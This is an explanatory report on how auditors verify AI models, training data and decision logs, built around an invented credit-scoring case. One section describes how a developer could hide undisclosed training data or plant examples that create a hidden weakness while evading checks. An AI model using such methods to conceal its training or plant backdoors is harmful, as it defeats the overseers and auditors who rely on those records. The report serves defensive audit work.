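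The software has three layers. The capture layer uses small programs attached to existing tools to send out an event when, for instance, a training run starts or somebody changes the live settings. People add their own events for approvals, waivers and attestations (formal statements, such as that a licence covers the data). Each of these events records the person responsible, the reason, the models or datasets concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents.

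The storage layer adds events to the end of a log and chains them with hashes, so that later changes are detectable. Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, further details, and the two hashes that form the chain. A signature is optional. The third layer lets an auditor check the chain, filter the events for one model and put them in order. An industry or regulator could add rules to the shared format, such as requiring an approval before every deployment.

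Ordinary experiment tracking, such as MLflow's, already covers much of the technical side. Developers use it to compare training runs and find the best one. Ojewale and colleagues add the human decisions and link them to the technical events through shared identifiers, so an auditor can check whether the company changed a setting before or after the approval. They also use append-only storage, whereas developers may be able to edit or delete ordinary tracking records. Their design has no separate event type for rejected alternatives, so the bank would have to require the stated reason for each approval to include them.

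To show that the design works, they built a small open-source Python library that records training events from a popular training tool and requests to a live model, and has a command for entering approvals. They haven't tested it with auditors and leave that to future research. They also acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, and that a busy system can generate millions of entries. Although they designed it for language models, most of the events would also suit a credit model. The design's main weakness seems to be that it relies on people to give useful reasons, since a manager can enter "looks fine" as the reason for an approval and the entry will still be valid.

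### What an auditor can check from each document

Most outsiders see only a finished document, if anything, and not the records of how the system was built. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Model cards made it normal to publish such information. But they usually describe a model at one release, and Ojewale and colleagues point out that people often compile them by hand from internal notes. An auditor who has the model and the data can rerun the published tests, but she usually can't find out who approved the model or what changed afterwards.

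The Annex IV documentation under the AI Act is a better source because it includes signed test reports and covers later changes and the system around the model. It does not have to include hashes, though, so a company could comply and still leave an auditor unsure which file a test report refers to.

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft templates, numbered AI 300-1, for documents that companies release to the public. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers datasets and models, and defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems to future work because they consider documentation practices for them less mature. The templates therefore don't cover the bank's cut-off or the loan officer's review, so a document could follow them fully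 and still omit the cut-off of 620 that turned the applicant's score into a recommendation to refuse.

The basic model template has one compulsory field, which must contain enough information to tell whether a given model is the one described. This is the right requirement, but the more detailed default version makes the best ways of checking it optional: a cryptographic signature, the earlier models from which the model derives, and a list of later changes. The draft requires a version identifier in the documentation of any dataset that outsiders can access, but only recommends one for models. Using the templates is voluntary.

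The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has criticised NIST for leaving out whole systems. It argues that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST took comments on the July draft until 16 September 2026 to inform a revision that could be final.

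| Format | What an auditor can check | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Published test results, if she has the model and data | Approvals, later changes, exact file |
| Annex IV file | Origin of data, design choices, signed tests, changes | Hashes, rejected models, the bank's own approval |
| NIST draft templates | Whether the document refers to this model or dataset | The surrounding system; often lineage and changes |
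| Audit trail | Order of events, who approved what and why | Causes, and anything nobody recorded |

### Models from a supplier

The software company that supplied the bank's model may have built it on someone else's. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey of people who publish or reuse models on Hugging Face, a large public model library. Both groups named scattered registries and undocumented base models as the main barriers to tracing where a model came from. A model may have gone through several rounds of further training, merging or compression. In the survey, 36% of publishers and 24% of reusers reported problems with intermediate changes they could no longer separate. Respondents who suspected a flaw mostly ran improvised tests.

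The bank can still obtain useful evidence. If the supplier delivers a file, the bank can hash it on arrival, test it on its own past applications, and keep the results with the contract and the documents it relied on. For earlier stages, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier share signed references to entries in its own log, together with hashes and a few non-sensitive details. An auditor could later confirm that an entry she inspects at the supplier matches the reference the bank received, without the supplier having to give the bank its training data. But if the supplier never recorded its base model, the bank cannot reconstruct that information, and the bank's record should state that the origin is unknown.

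### Hosted models that change without notice

Suppose the software company adds a language model that reads applicants' income from their payslips, and another firm runs the model on its own servers. Neither the bank nor the software company has the model file, so neither can hash it.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about the models they host. All nine offered dated or versioned identifiers, and five documented how to request a fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One author did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covered only what outsiders can see, so the developers may have much better internal records.

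Requesting a dated model version helps, but other parts of the system can still vary. OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each answer, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings under six model names. Even the most stable dated version returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. An auditor therefore can't use the fingerprint as a fixed reference. The variation doesn't show that the model itself changed, because a fingerprint may also reflect different hardware or software, and OpenAI has not published exactly what it covers.

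The software company can record the exact model identifier it requested, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends, instead of a general name that the host may redirect. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a claim about a hosted model should specify: the model family, version, numerical precision, settings for generating answers and interface behaviour. The company can also send the model the same payslips every day and keep the answers. If the answers suddenly shift, it will know roughly when something changed, though not what.

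*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more sensitive test, which tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. It detected changes as small as a single step of further training, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned these probabilities.

An auditor can ask simple questions to check whether a host is running a different model from the one it advertises. In *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Of 96 services on OpenRouter, 92 matched their description. One listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared to be Google's Gemma 4. Its operator said it was running Meta's official release but did not explain why the service counted words the way Gemma does. Such tests also face a legal obstacle, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of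 the nine developers had terms that restrict or might discourage benchmarking.

Stronger proof requires the host's cooperation. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A host could also run the model in secure hardware that signs a statement of which model and settings produced each answer, but Ristea and Mavroudis expect this to be expensive at commercial scale. If the bank needs certainty and the host won't provide it, the bank or the software company would have to run a model itself.

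### Training that does not repeat exactly

An auditor may want to retrain version 3 to check that the recorded data and code really produced it. A slight difference in her copy doesn't prove fraud, because training involves random choices and computers round numbers, which makes the order of calculations matter. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504 after rounding, and adding 65,504 to that gives 0. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences can accumulate over a training run.

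Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism from reproducibility in *OPEN-1B*. A deterministic calculation gives the same result each time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives exactly the same result on different hardware too. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers can make training repeatable on one platform and software release with a fixed seed and suitable settings, but they usually can't guarantee this across platforms. The bank's record therefore includes the software versions and processor type.

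Many credit models are small enough to retrain on the original setup with little compute, and an exact match with the original model is then a realistic goal. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) is therefore too strong as a general rule when it concludes that nobody can reconstruct afterwards how a model was built, so the original record is the only authoritative account.

Donaghy and colleagues have shown that training can be checked exactly, even for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every calculation, published the data and code, and saved a hash of the model's state at each training step. An auditor can replay any single step on ordinary hardware and compare the hashes, and many auditors together could cover the whole run. This would expose undisclosed training data but would not remove biases in the disclosed data. Training cost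 about five times as much as with standard software, which is a lot to ask of a large developer. Badash and colleagues avoid slowing the original training. They reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, provided the auditor knows which type of GPU the developer used. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in neural networks but not the only one, so their method cannot yet check a complete training run.

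When an exact match isn't possible, the auditor can compare the two models' decisions. Overall accuracy is a poor test because two equally accurate models may disagree about particular people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes a way to measure such disagreements, in one case by training 253 models with different seeds and settings to predict whether someone has a job. The auditor should decide how much difference she will accept before comparing the two models' scores for each applicant.

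If the software company kept the model file and the bank kept the applicant's data, the auditor can establish what happened to her in May by running the original model again, without retraining it. Retraining only tests the account of where the model came from. Keeping the file is therefore the cheapest protection against training that can't be repeated.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows |
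|---|---|
| Staff wrote the documents after the fact | The earliest saved copy is newer than the approval that relies on it, or the text mentions results nobody had yet |
| The registry does not match the running model | The file on the server has a different hash, or an old application gets a different score |
| The tests belong to another version | The hash in the test report differs from the hash of the approved model |
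| The record uses a label that moves | Entries name "latest" or a model family instead of a fixed version |
| Someone made an urgent change outside the process | The live settings changed with no earlier approval |
| Developers kept only the winning model | The tracker contains one training run for a model that took months to develop |

Amironesei and Dunietz advise companies to document their work throughout development instead of waiting until a model is nearly finished. This makes records written late easier to detect, because a genuine record contains drafts, corrections and abandoned plans from different dates. If a file is polished and has a single date, staff may have written it late, which is a good reason to ask for the drafts.

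Anyone who can edit both the registry and the server's reports can make them agree. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore requires that a claim specify who writes the records that would settle it. If the model runs on the bank's servers, the bank should calculate the hash itself. If it runs at the software company, the bank can regularly submit a fixed set of test applications and compare the scores with those from its acceptance test. The company can also send the bank the hash of each document on the day of approval. The bank's copy of the hash would later show that the document existed by then and that nobody has rewritten it since.

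## Tracing where the training data came from

An auditor can use the hash in the record for version 3 of the bank's model to confirm that a data file is release 5 of the software company's loan records. But she can't tell from the hash who collected those records, whether the model was trained on other data, or which past loans caused the model to count a short time in a job against the applicant refused on 14 May.

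People use "tracing the data" for three different questions, and each needs different evidence. Documents can show what a training set contained, but only evidence from the training run can show that a particular model learned from it. To find out which examples shaped a result, the auditor has to work out how the model would have behaved without them.

The expert group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) asks whether an organisation can trace which data the system used to make a certain decision, but the wording is ambiguous. It could mean the income the applicant typed in, which the bank can look up in its decision log, or the loan records used to train the model, which only the software company has. The question follows one about the quality of input data, which suggests that the group meant the applicant's data. But the group introduces the whole set of questions as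 a check on how well the organisation has documented the system's development, which points to the training data. An organisation that answers yes should specify which data it can trace.

### What the training set contained

A lineage record should cover the source of the data, the dates, the legal basis, any licence, the methods used to collect and label the data, and what the developer filtered out, merged or deleted. The licence and the legal basis need separate entries. A contract with a lender may allow a software company to copy loan records, but data protection law also requires a legal basis for using the borrowers' personal data.

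The following record is invented. It covers one column of release 5, the borrower's time in their current job.

| Step | Entry for "time in current job" |
|---|---|
| Source | Lender A: 61,000 loans from 2019 to 2023. Lender B: 24,000 loans from 2021 to 2023 |
| Received | 10 October, from both lenders |
| Licence | Contracts allow use in credit models until the end of 2028, without resale |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests, under the software company's assessment of 2 October. The lenders first collected the data to decide on loans |
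| Collection | Lender A asked when the job began. Lender B asked applicants to tick "under 1 year", "1 to 3 years" or "over 3 years" |
| Labelling | None for this column. A loan counts as defaulted if a payment was over 90 days late within two years |
| Filtering | Company dropped 2,100 loans from lender A because the job began after the application |
| Merging | Company turned lender B's three answers into 6, 24 and 60 months |
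| Gaps | Company filled 4,100 blanks with the median, 31 months |
| Deletions | 140 borrowers' records, after they asked for erasure |
| Result | 82,760 loans, fixed on 12 January |

The auditor can first check that the numbers add up, which they do here, and then look for steps that changed the meaning of the data. The training set lists six months of employment for Lender B's borrowers whether they had been in their job for two weeks or eleven months. The blanks may be a worse problem, because some of the people who left the question empty probably had no job, and the company recorded them as employed for more than two and a half years. She could not have found either problem from the finished file alone, because it contains only a column of plausible numbers.

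Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a more general document, the datasheet, in 2018. In it, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. A datasheet helps a developer decide whether to use a dataset, but it usually describes the dataset as a whole and may not record individual changes, such as the conversion of three tick boxes into months.

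Both kinds of document can also make the work look tidier than it was. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that people build datasets through repeated, improvised decisions and then document them as a clean sequence, which hides where somebody could have objected. The documentation of the bank's data would be more useful if it gave a reason for each step. If an auditor read "Filled with the median because the model cannot handle blanks", they could at least see that nobody had considered who left the blanks.

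Public datasets have often lacked basic information about their origins and licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning language models (training them further for particular tasks). Legal and AI experts traced each dataset's sources, licence and conditions. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had licence error rates above 50%. One cause is repackaging, in which someone combines older datasets into a new collection and uploads it with a single licence, or none. The next developer then copies what the hosting site shows.

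The initiative's later work suggests that even when a dataset is labelled correctly, an auditor also has to check the terms of its original sources. In a 2024 study of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, its researchers found that less than a third had restrictive licences, but that over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Another 2024 study, of 14,000 web domains, showed that these terms can change quickly. Within a year, website owners had fully restricted crawling of more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a large public collection of web text. The date of collection therefore matters, because a page may have been open to crawlers in March and closed in June.

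### Proving which data a model learned from

A lineage record can accurately describe a dataset that differs from the one used to train the audited model. For example, the software company might train version 3 of its model on release 5 of the dataset plus a purchased list of people who had taken out payday loans, then give the auditor only release 5.

For a small credit model, the auditor can retrain on release 5 and compare the results. A match makes a large undisclosed addition unlikely, but different datasets can produce the same model. For example, a model that predicts only the average repayment rate will predict 80% whether it was trained on 50 loans with 40 repaid or 100 loans with 80 repaid. Two datasets are unlikely to produce the same complex model by accident, but a dishonest developer could try to construct a second dataset, or a starting point for training, that leads to the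 same result.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a procedure to prevent this for neural networks that are too expensive to retrain in full:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a number of its own choice, and hashes the result. This becomes the random seed.
2. The seed fixes the model's starting parameters and the order in which it will see the examples. Changing a single character in one example gives a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily swap in another dataset afterwards. The last examples in the order stay out of training, for comparison.
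3. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters as checkpoints. The auditor then receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and checks the starting parameters.
5. She tests each checkpoint on about 1% of the examples the model has supposedly just seen. A model briefly overfits to recent examples, so it should predict them better than the ones left out of training.
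6. She measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints. Where something looks odd, she repeats that segment of training and checks whether she ends up close to the next checkpoint.

For the fifth step, the auditor subtracts the model's error on each example from its average error on the examples left out. If the average error is 3.2 and the error on the example is 3.0, the difference is 0.2. In honest training, this difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model sees the example and then slowly fades.

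Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They simulated a developer who joins two training runs to hide the data used in one of them. The parameters jumped at the join, and the model showed no memorisation of the data segments before that point. When they smoothed the jump with made-up checkpoints, those checkpoints had not memorised the data they had supposedly been trained on.

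Undisclosed extra data were harder to find, because the memorisation test can't detect examples the auditor doesn't have. But when the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the parameters moved noticeably further than usual, and repeating the segment confirmed the problem.

The new tests use about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training. Repeating one of the GPT-2 run's 18 equal segments would take about another 5.6%. The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce the training closely enough.

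A developer who lies about much of its training data risks being caught, but it could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without detection. The procedure therefore cannot establish that a model was not trained on a particular copyrighted book, or that nobody planted a few examples to create a hidden weakness. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from attempts it makes during training, because nobody can fix those data in advance. This limitation matters much more now than it did in 2023, since developers use reinforcement learning heavily in their leading models.

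Later researchers have improved parts of the procedure. The exact replay that Donaghy and colleagues developed removes the need to judge whether two checkpoints are close enough, but the auditor must still see the data. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can use cryptography to prove, without revealing the data or the model, that it carried out the training correctly. For an image model with 10 million parameters, the auditor could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, proving a run of 18,000 steps, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would take more than six months.

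Authors and borrowers who suspect that a developer used their data usually have no access to the training run. They can test whether the model predicts their text unusually well, but Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this cannot prove anything unless they know how often the test gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues proposed that an author write 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random and keep the rest private. If a model later predicts the published string better than all the others, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 1,000. The author has to publish the string before the developer collects the data.

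### Which examples shaped a decision

Training data attribution means estimating how much a particular training example contributed to a model's output. The basic idea is to compare the output with what the model would have produced if it had been trained without that example.

Suppose a simple model predicts the repayment rate of people new in their jobs from 50 past borrowers, 40 of whom repaid. It predicts 80%. Without one of the ten who defaulted, it would predict 40 out of 49, or 81.6%, so that borrower's influence is minus 1.6 percentage points. The other nine each have the same influence. If a bank refused an applicant because of the 80% prediction, the ten defaulters together caused the refusal, but no single borrower did.

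Calculating this exactly for release 5 would require 82,760 retrainings. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a method from statistics, called influence functions, to estimate the effect without any retraining. If a developer gives training example z slightly more weight, the model's error on a test case t changes in proportion to

−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, and ∇L(z) is the direction in which training example z pulls the parameters. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the parameters, and ∇L(t) shows how changing the parameters affects the error on test case t. The formula gives a large value when z pulls the parameters in a direction that affects the error on t and the other data constrain them only weakly in that direction.

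This works well for simple models such as logistic regression, which is common in credit scoring. The method assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. Later studies found that its estimates for neural networks often differ from the result of removing the example and retraining. In the bank's case, the auditor would do better to retrain without a whole group of records. She could remove lender B's 24,000 loans, retrain the model and score the refused applicant again to see whether the tick boxes made the difference.

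For language models, an approach that takes less computation is to search the training data for text that also appears in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Within seconds, it finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training set, which contains trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and shows the documents that contain them. It is fast because it searches a sorted index, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, so doubling the data adds only about one step to each search.

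OLMoTrace depends on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a small test in which researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared.

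Even an exact match shows only that the text was in the training set. The phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, so the model might have produced it without this one. A document can also influence an answer without sharing any wording with it, for instance if it is in another language. In 2024, researchers at Google compared ordinary text search with an influence method on a model with 8 billion parameters. Text search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while the influence method was better at finding the examples that made the model more likely to state it. The two methods agreed more closely as models grew. An auditor who finds a matching document therefore has good evidence of what the training set contains, but would still need to test whether that document contributed to the answer.

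### The EU's public summary of training content

Outsiders cannot use most of these methods on commercial language models, because developers keep the training data secret. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty does not cover a credit model, but if the software company added a language model to read payslips, it would cover that model. The bank may have no other way to learn about that model's training data.

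Providers have to use the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, and the required detail depends on the source:

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
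| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Its own web crawling | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated them |
| Anything else | A description in words |

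The provider must also describe how it honored website owners' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content. If it continues training on new data that affect the summary's contents, it must update the summary at least every six months. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027.

The template is coarse. Providers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. They have to name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning more than 3% of all their public data of the same kind, so no provider has to name more than 33 text datasets. If a provider's public text came in equal amounts from the 44 collections in the 2023 licence audit, each would make up 2.3% and the provider would not have to name any of them.

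The domain list is the most detailed part. A provider that used content from 2 million domains would have to name the 200,000 that supplied the most content, so a local newspaper or a photographer with a small website will probably not appear. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the scope of this list caused confusion from the start.

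### How providers have complied

Hardly any providers complied in the first months. The duty already applied, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five on up to 242 points.

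The document on Apertus, a public Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of the six large developers. It also listed 46 models without a summary that, on a preliminary assessment, should have had one. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness, including all those from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small provider, received the top grades.

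These grades don't measure legal compliance directly, because the researchers count optional fields as compulsory. The researchers also skip fields that don't apply, which favours some providers. Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness in January although it had to disclose very little.

However, some of the gaps are in compulsory fields. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had said which websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions they had used, so nobody could look up whether a given page was included. Some left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where it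 had trained them differently.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the form, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work.

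### The dispute over detail

Rights holders want to know whether a developer used their works. The European Commission decided not to require a list of works because the AI Act asks only for a "summary", which should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. It also wanted to protect trade secrets, such as the exact mix of sources. Licensed data need little disclosure because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know their works were used.

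Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own version of the template, says the Commission adopted the categories it had proposed but weakened the substance. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it particularly criticises the broad ranges, having wanted precise figures on size and composition.

Developers object even to less detailed rules. California has required a high-level summary of training data since January 2026. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and the disclosure of trade secrets. Orr reports that a federal court rejected the challenge in March and that xAI has appealed. OpenAI's summary under the law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would also describe most of its competitors' training data.

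The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the case is before the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded in November that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) therefore treats the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible, though the court need not follow it. A publisher can hardly supply evidence of training if only the developer knows which articles it used.

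A perfect summary would not have settled the rest of the case either. Szpunar thinks the chatbot probably looked up the publisher's articles when answering questions, and the template excludes data that a model only looks up while in use, unless the model also learns from them.

The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a domain that is not on the public list. This is a reasonable compromise, because a yes or no about one domain would reveal very little about a developer's methods but would tell a small publisher what it wants to know. However, answering is voluntary. A Commission consultation on copyright and AI, which closed on 3 November 2026, gave critics another chance to ask for changes. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) calls for best practices for applying the template and for an EU register of opt-outs.

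Orr's more basic objection is that even a longer list would not explain why a developer included some data and left out other data. Nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers choose pages, and research on other crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-connected websites in English. That is a good argument for asking developers to explain their choices as well, but the list would still be useful, because a publisher who wants to enforce her copyright needs to know what the developer took.

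### Data that resist tracing

Web pages are hard to trace even for a developer that keeps good records. A page's address doesn't identify its contents, because the owner may change them the next day. The same article may also appear on dozens of sites. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, and the copy they keep may come from a site that had no right to publish it. The lineage record should therefore include the date the crawler fetched each page, a hash of the page as fetched, and the address of every copy, including those removed.

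When a developer trains a model on synthetic data, such as text that a second model wrote, tracing the data means tracing the second model's training data too. The EU template handles this by linking the developer's summary to the second model's summary, but that second summary may not exist. The second model may be too old to need one before August 2027. If the provider never put the second model on the market, it only has to describe that model's training data in general terms, and only if it knows what the data were and rights holders need the information. The template's synthetic data category also covers only data that the provider generated or commissioned. If a crawler collects web pages that somebody wrote with a chatbot, the developer reports them as ordinary web data and may not know that a chatbot was used.

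Other models also affect credit data in a less obvious way. Release 5 includes only people who received a loan, and an earlier scoring system probably helped select them. If that system refused most people who were new in their jobs, the new model has few examples of how such people repay. Some developers estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, which adds another model's guesses to the training set as if they were facts. The lineage record should identify the system that selected the borrowers and mark every estimated outcome.

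### Deleting data that an auditor may want

A borrower whose loan is in release 5 may have the right to have the record erased, even if an auditor might later need it to trace the training data. Better records cannot fully resolve this conflict. EU data protection law makes exceptions, such as when a company needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep them, but a general wish to be ready for an audit is probably not enough.

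When the software company erases a loan, the file also stops matching its recorded hash, and an auditor can't tell a lawful deletion from tampering. The company can avoid this by hashing each loan separately and then hashing the list of hashes. When it erases a loan, it keeps that loan's hash, the date and the reason, so the auditor can confirm that the other 82,759 loans are unchanged. The company should add a long random value to each loan before hashing it, and destroy that value together with the loan. Otherwise, somebody could try likely combinations of income and date of birth until one produced the same hash.

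Deleting a record from the training data does not remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record. The bank changes its model three times a year, so a deletion can take effect in the next version. For models that take a lot of computing to retrain, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019 dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, one deletion requires retraining on only 5% of the data, although models trained on less data may be less accurate.

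Timing matters most for sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that a provider uses to look for bias. The AI Act requires the provider to delete these data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who arrives a year later may find only the test report. If the bank wants an auditor to verify that test or repeat the training on the original data, it should arrange this before approving the model, while the data still exist. The auditor can then keep the signed results and the code without keeping any personal data.

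## Logging each decision

The auditor needs the decision log to find out what data the model received about the applicant whom the bank refused on 14 May, how it scored her and what the loan officer did next. The records on version 3 and its training data don't contain this information, however complete they are. For credit scoring, the AI Act leaves the contents of the log largely to the bank and the software company. They have to choose the fields before the first application arrives, because they can't add data in November that the server didn't record in May.

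### One complete entry

This entry is invented, like the rest of the bank example, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Scored 14 May, 10:42:07 UTC; reviewed 14:05 to 14:09 UTC |
| Case identifier | 014712 |
| Input | Income €2,900 a month and 4 months in current job, both typed by applicant; existing debts €3,100, from credit bureau at 10:42:05; requested loan €12,000 over 48 months. Stored copy: 60fd…b218 |
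| Model version | Version 3, file 7c1e…a904 |
| Rule version | Lending rules 9: d815…3e70 |
| Score | 604 |
| Threshold | 620 |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Reviewer's action | Loan officer L-07 accepted the recommendation |
| Reviewer's reason | "Only 4 months in job. Payslips confirm income. No guarantor." |
| Final decision | Refused, 14 May, 14:09 UTC |

The entry needs separate times for the score and the review, because the officer reviewed the case more than three hours after the model scored it. The case identifier should be a number that means nothing outside the bank, which keeps the applicant's name out of the log. Staff should put the same number on her complaint.

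Recording the input takes the most care. The log should hold both the value a person entered and any value the program calculated from it, with their units and sources. For example, if an applicant enters her yearly income and a program divides it by twelve, an auditor needs both figures to see what she typed and check the division.

The lending rules need their own version number because the bank can move the cut-off or add an affordability rule without changing the model. Logging the recommendation as well as the score and threshold lets an auditor check that they agree. If an entry showed a score of 640, a threshold of 620 and a recommendation to refuse, the auditor would know that another rule had applied or that the software had a fault.

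The log should also record anything that went wrong while the system was making the decision. VDE's article *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft logging standard under which logs should include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and whether the system notified the user. If the credit bureau had not answered and the system had assumed average debts, the applicant's entry would need to record both.

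### What each missing field costs

| Missing field | Question that nobody can answer from the entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Was the credit bureau's information current, and was the waiver for version 3 still in force? |
| Case identifier | Which of the year's 40,000 entries is hers? |
| Input | Did the model receive her real income? |
| Model version | Which model produced the score? |
| Rule version | Which rules applied besides the cut-off? |
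| Score | How close did she come to approval? |
| Threshold | Why did 604 lead to a refusal? |
| Recommendation | Did the loan officer follow the system or overrule it? |
| Reviewer's action | Did anyone look at the case before the bank refused her? |
| Reviewer's reason | Why did the officer agree? |
| Final decision | Did she get the loan? |

Other records can fill some of these gaps. If the model version is missing, the auditor can check the scoring server's records for the file it had loaded at the time, though this fails if the bank was testing two versions at once. She can recalculate a missing score from the input and the model. A missing reason is usually lost for good, because an officer who handles thousands of cases a year is unlikely to remember this one.

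*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how many of the relevant actions appear in a log and how many of the required fields each entry contains. A log that had an entry for all 40,000 decisions but left out the inputs would score perfectly on the first measure and be useless for investigating most complaints.

They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the organisation followed the rule, however many events it recorded. For example, the bank might require officers to give a reason whenever they refuse somebody within 20 points of the cut-off. The applicant was 16 points short, so this rule would apply to her, but without a field for reasons the auditor could not check whether officers had followed it for her or for anyone else.

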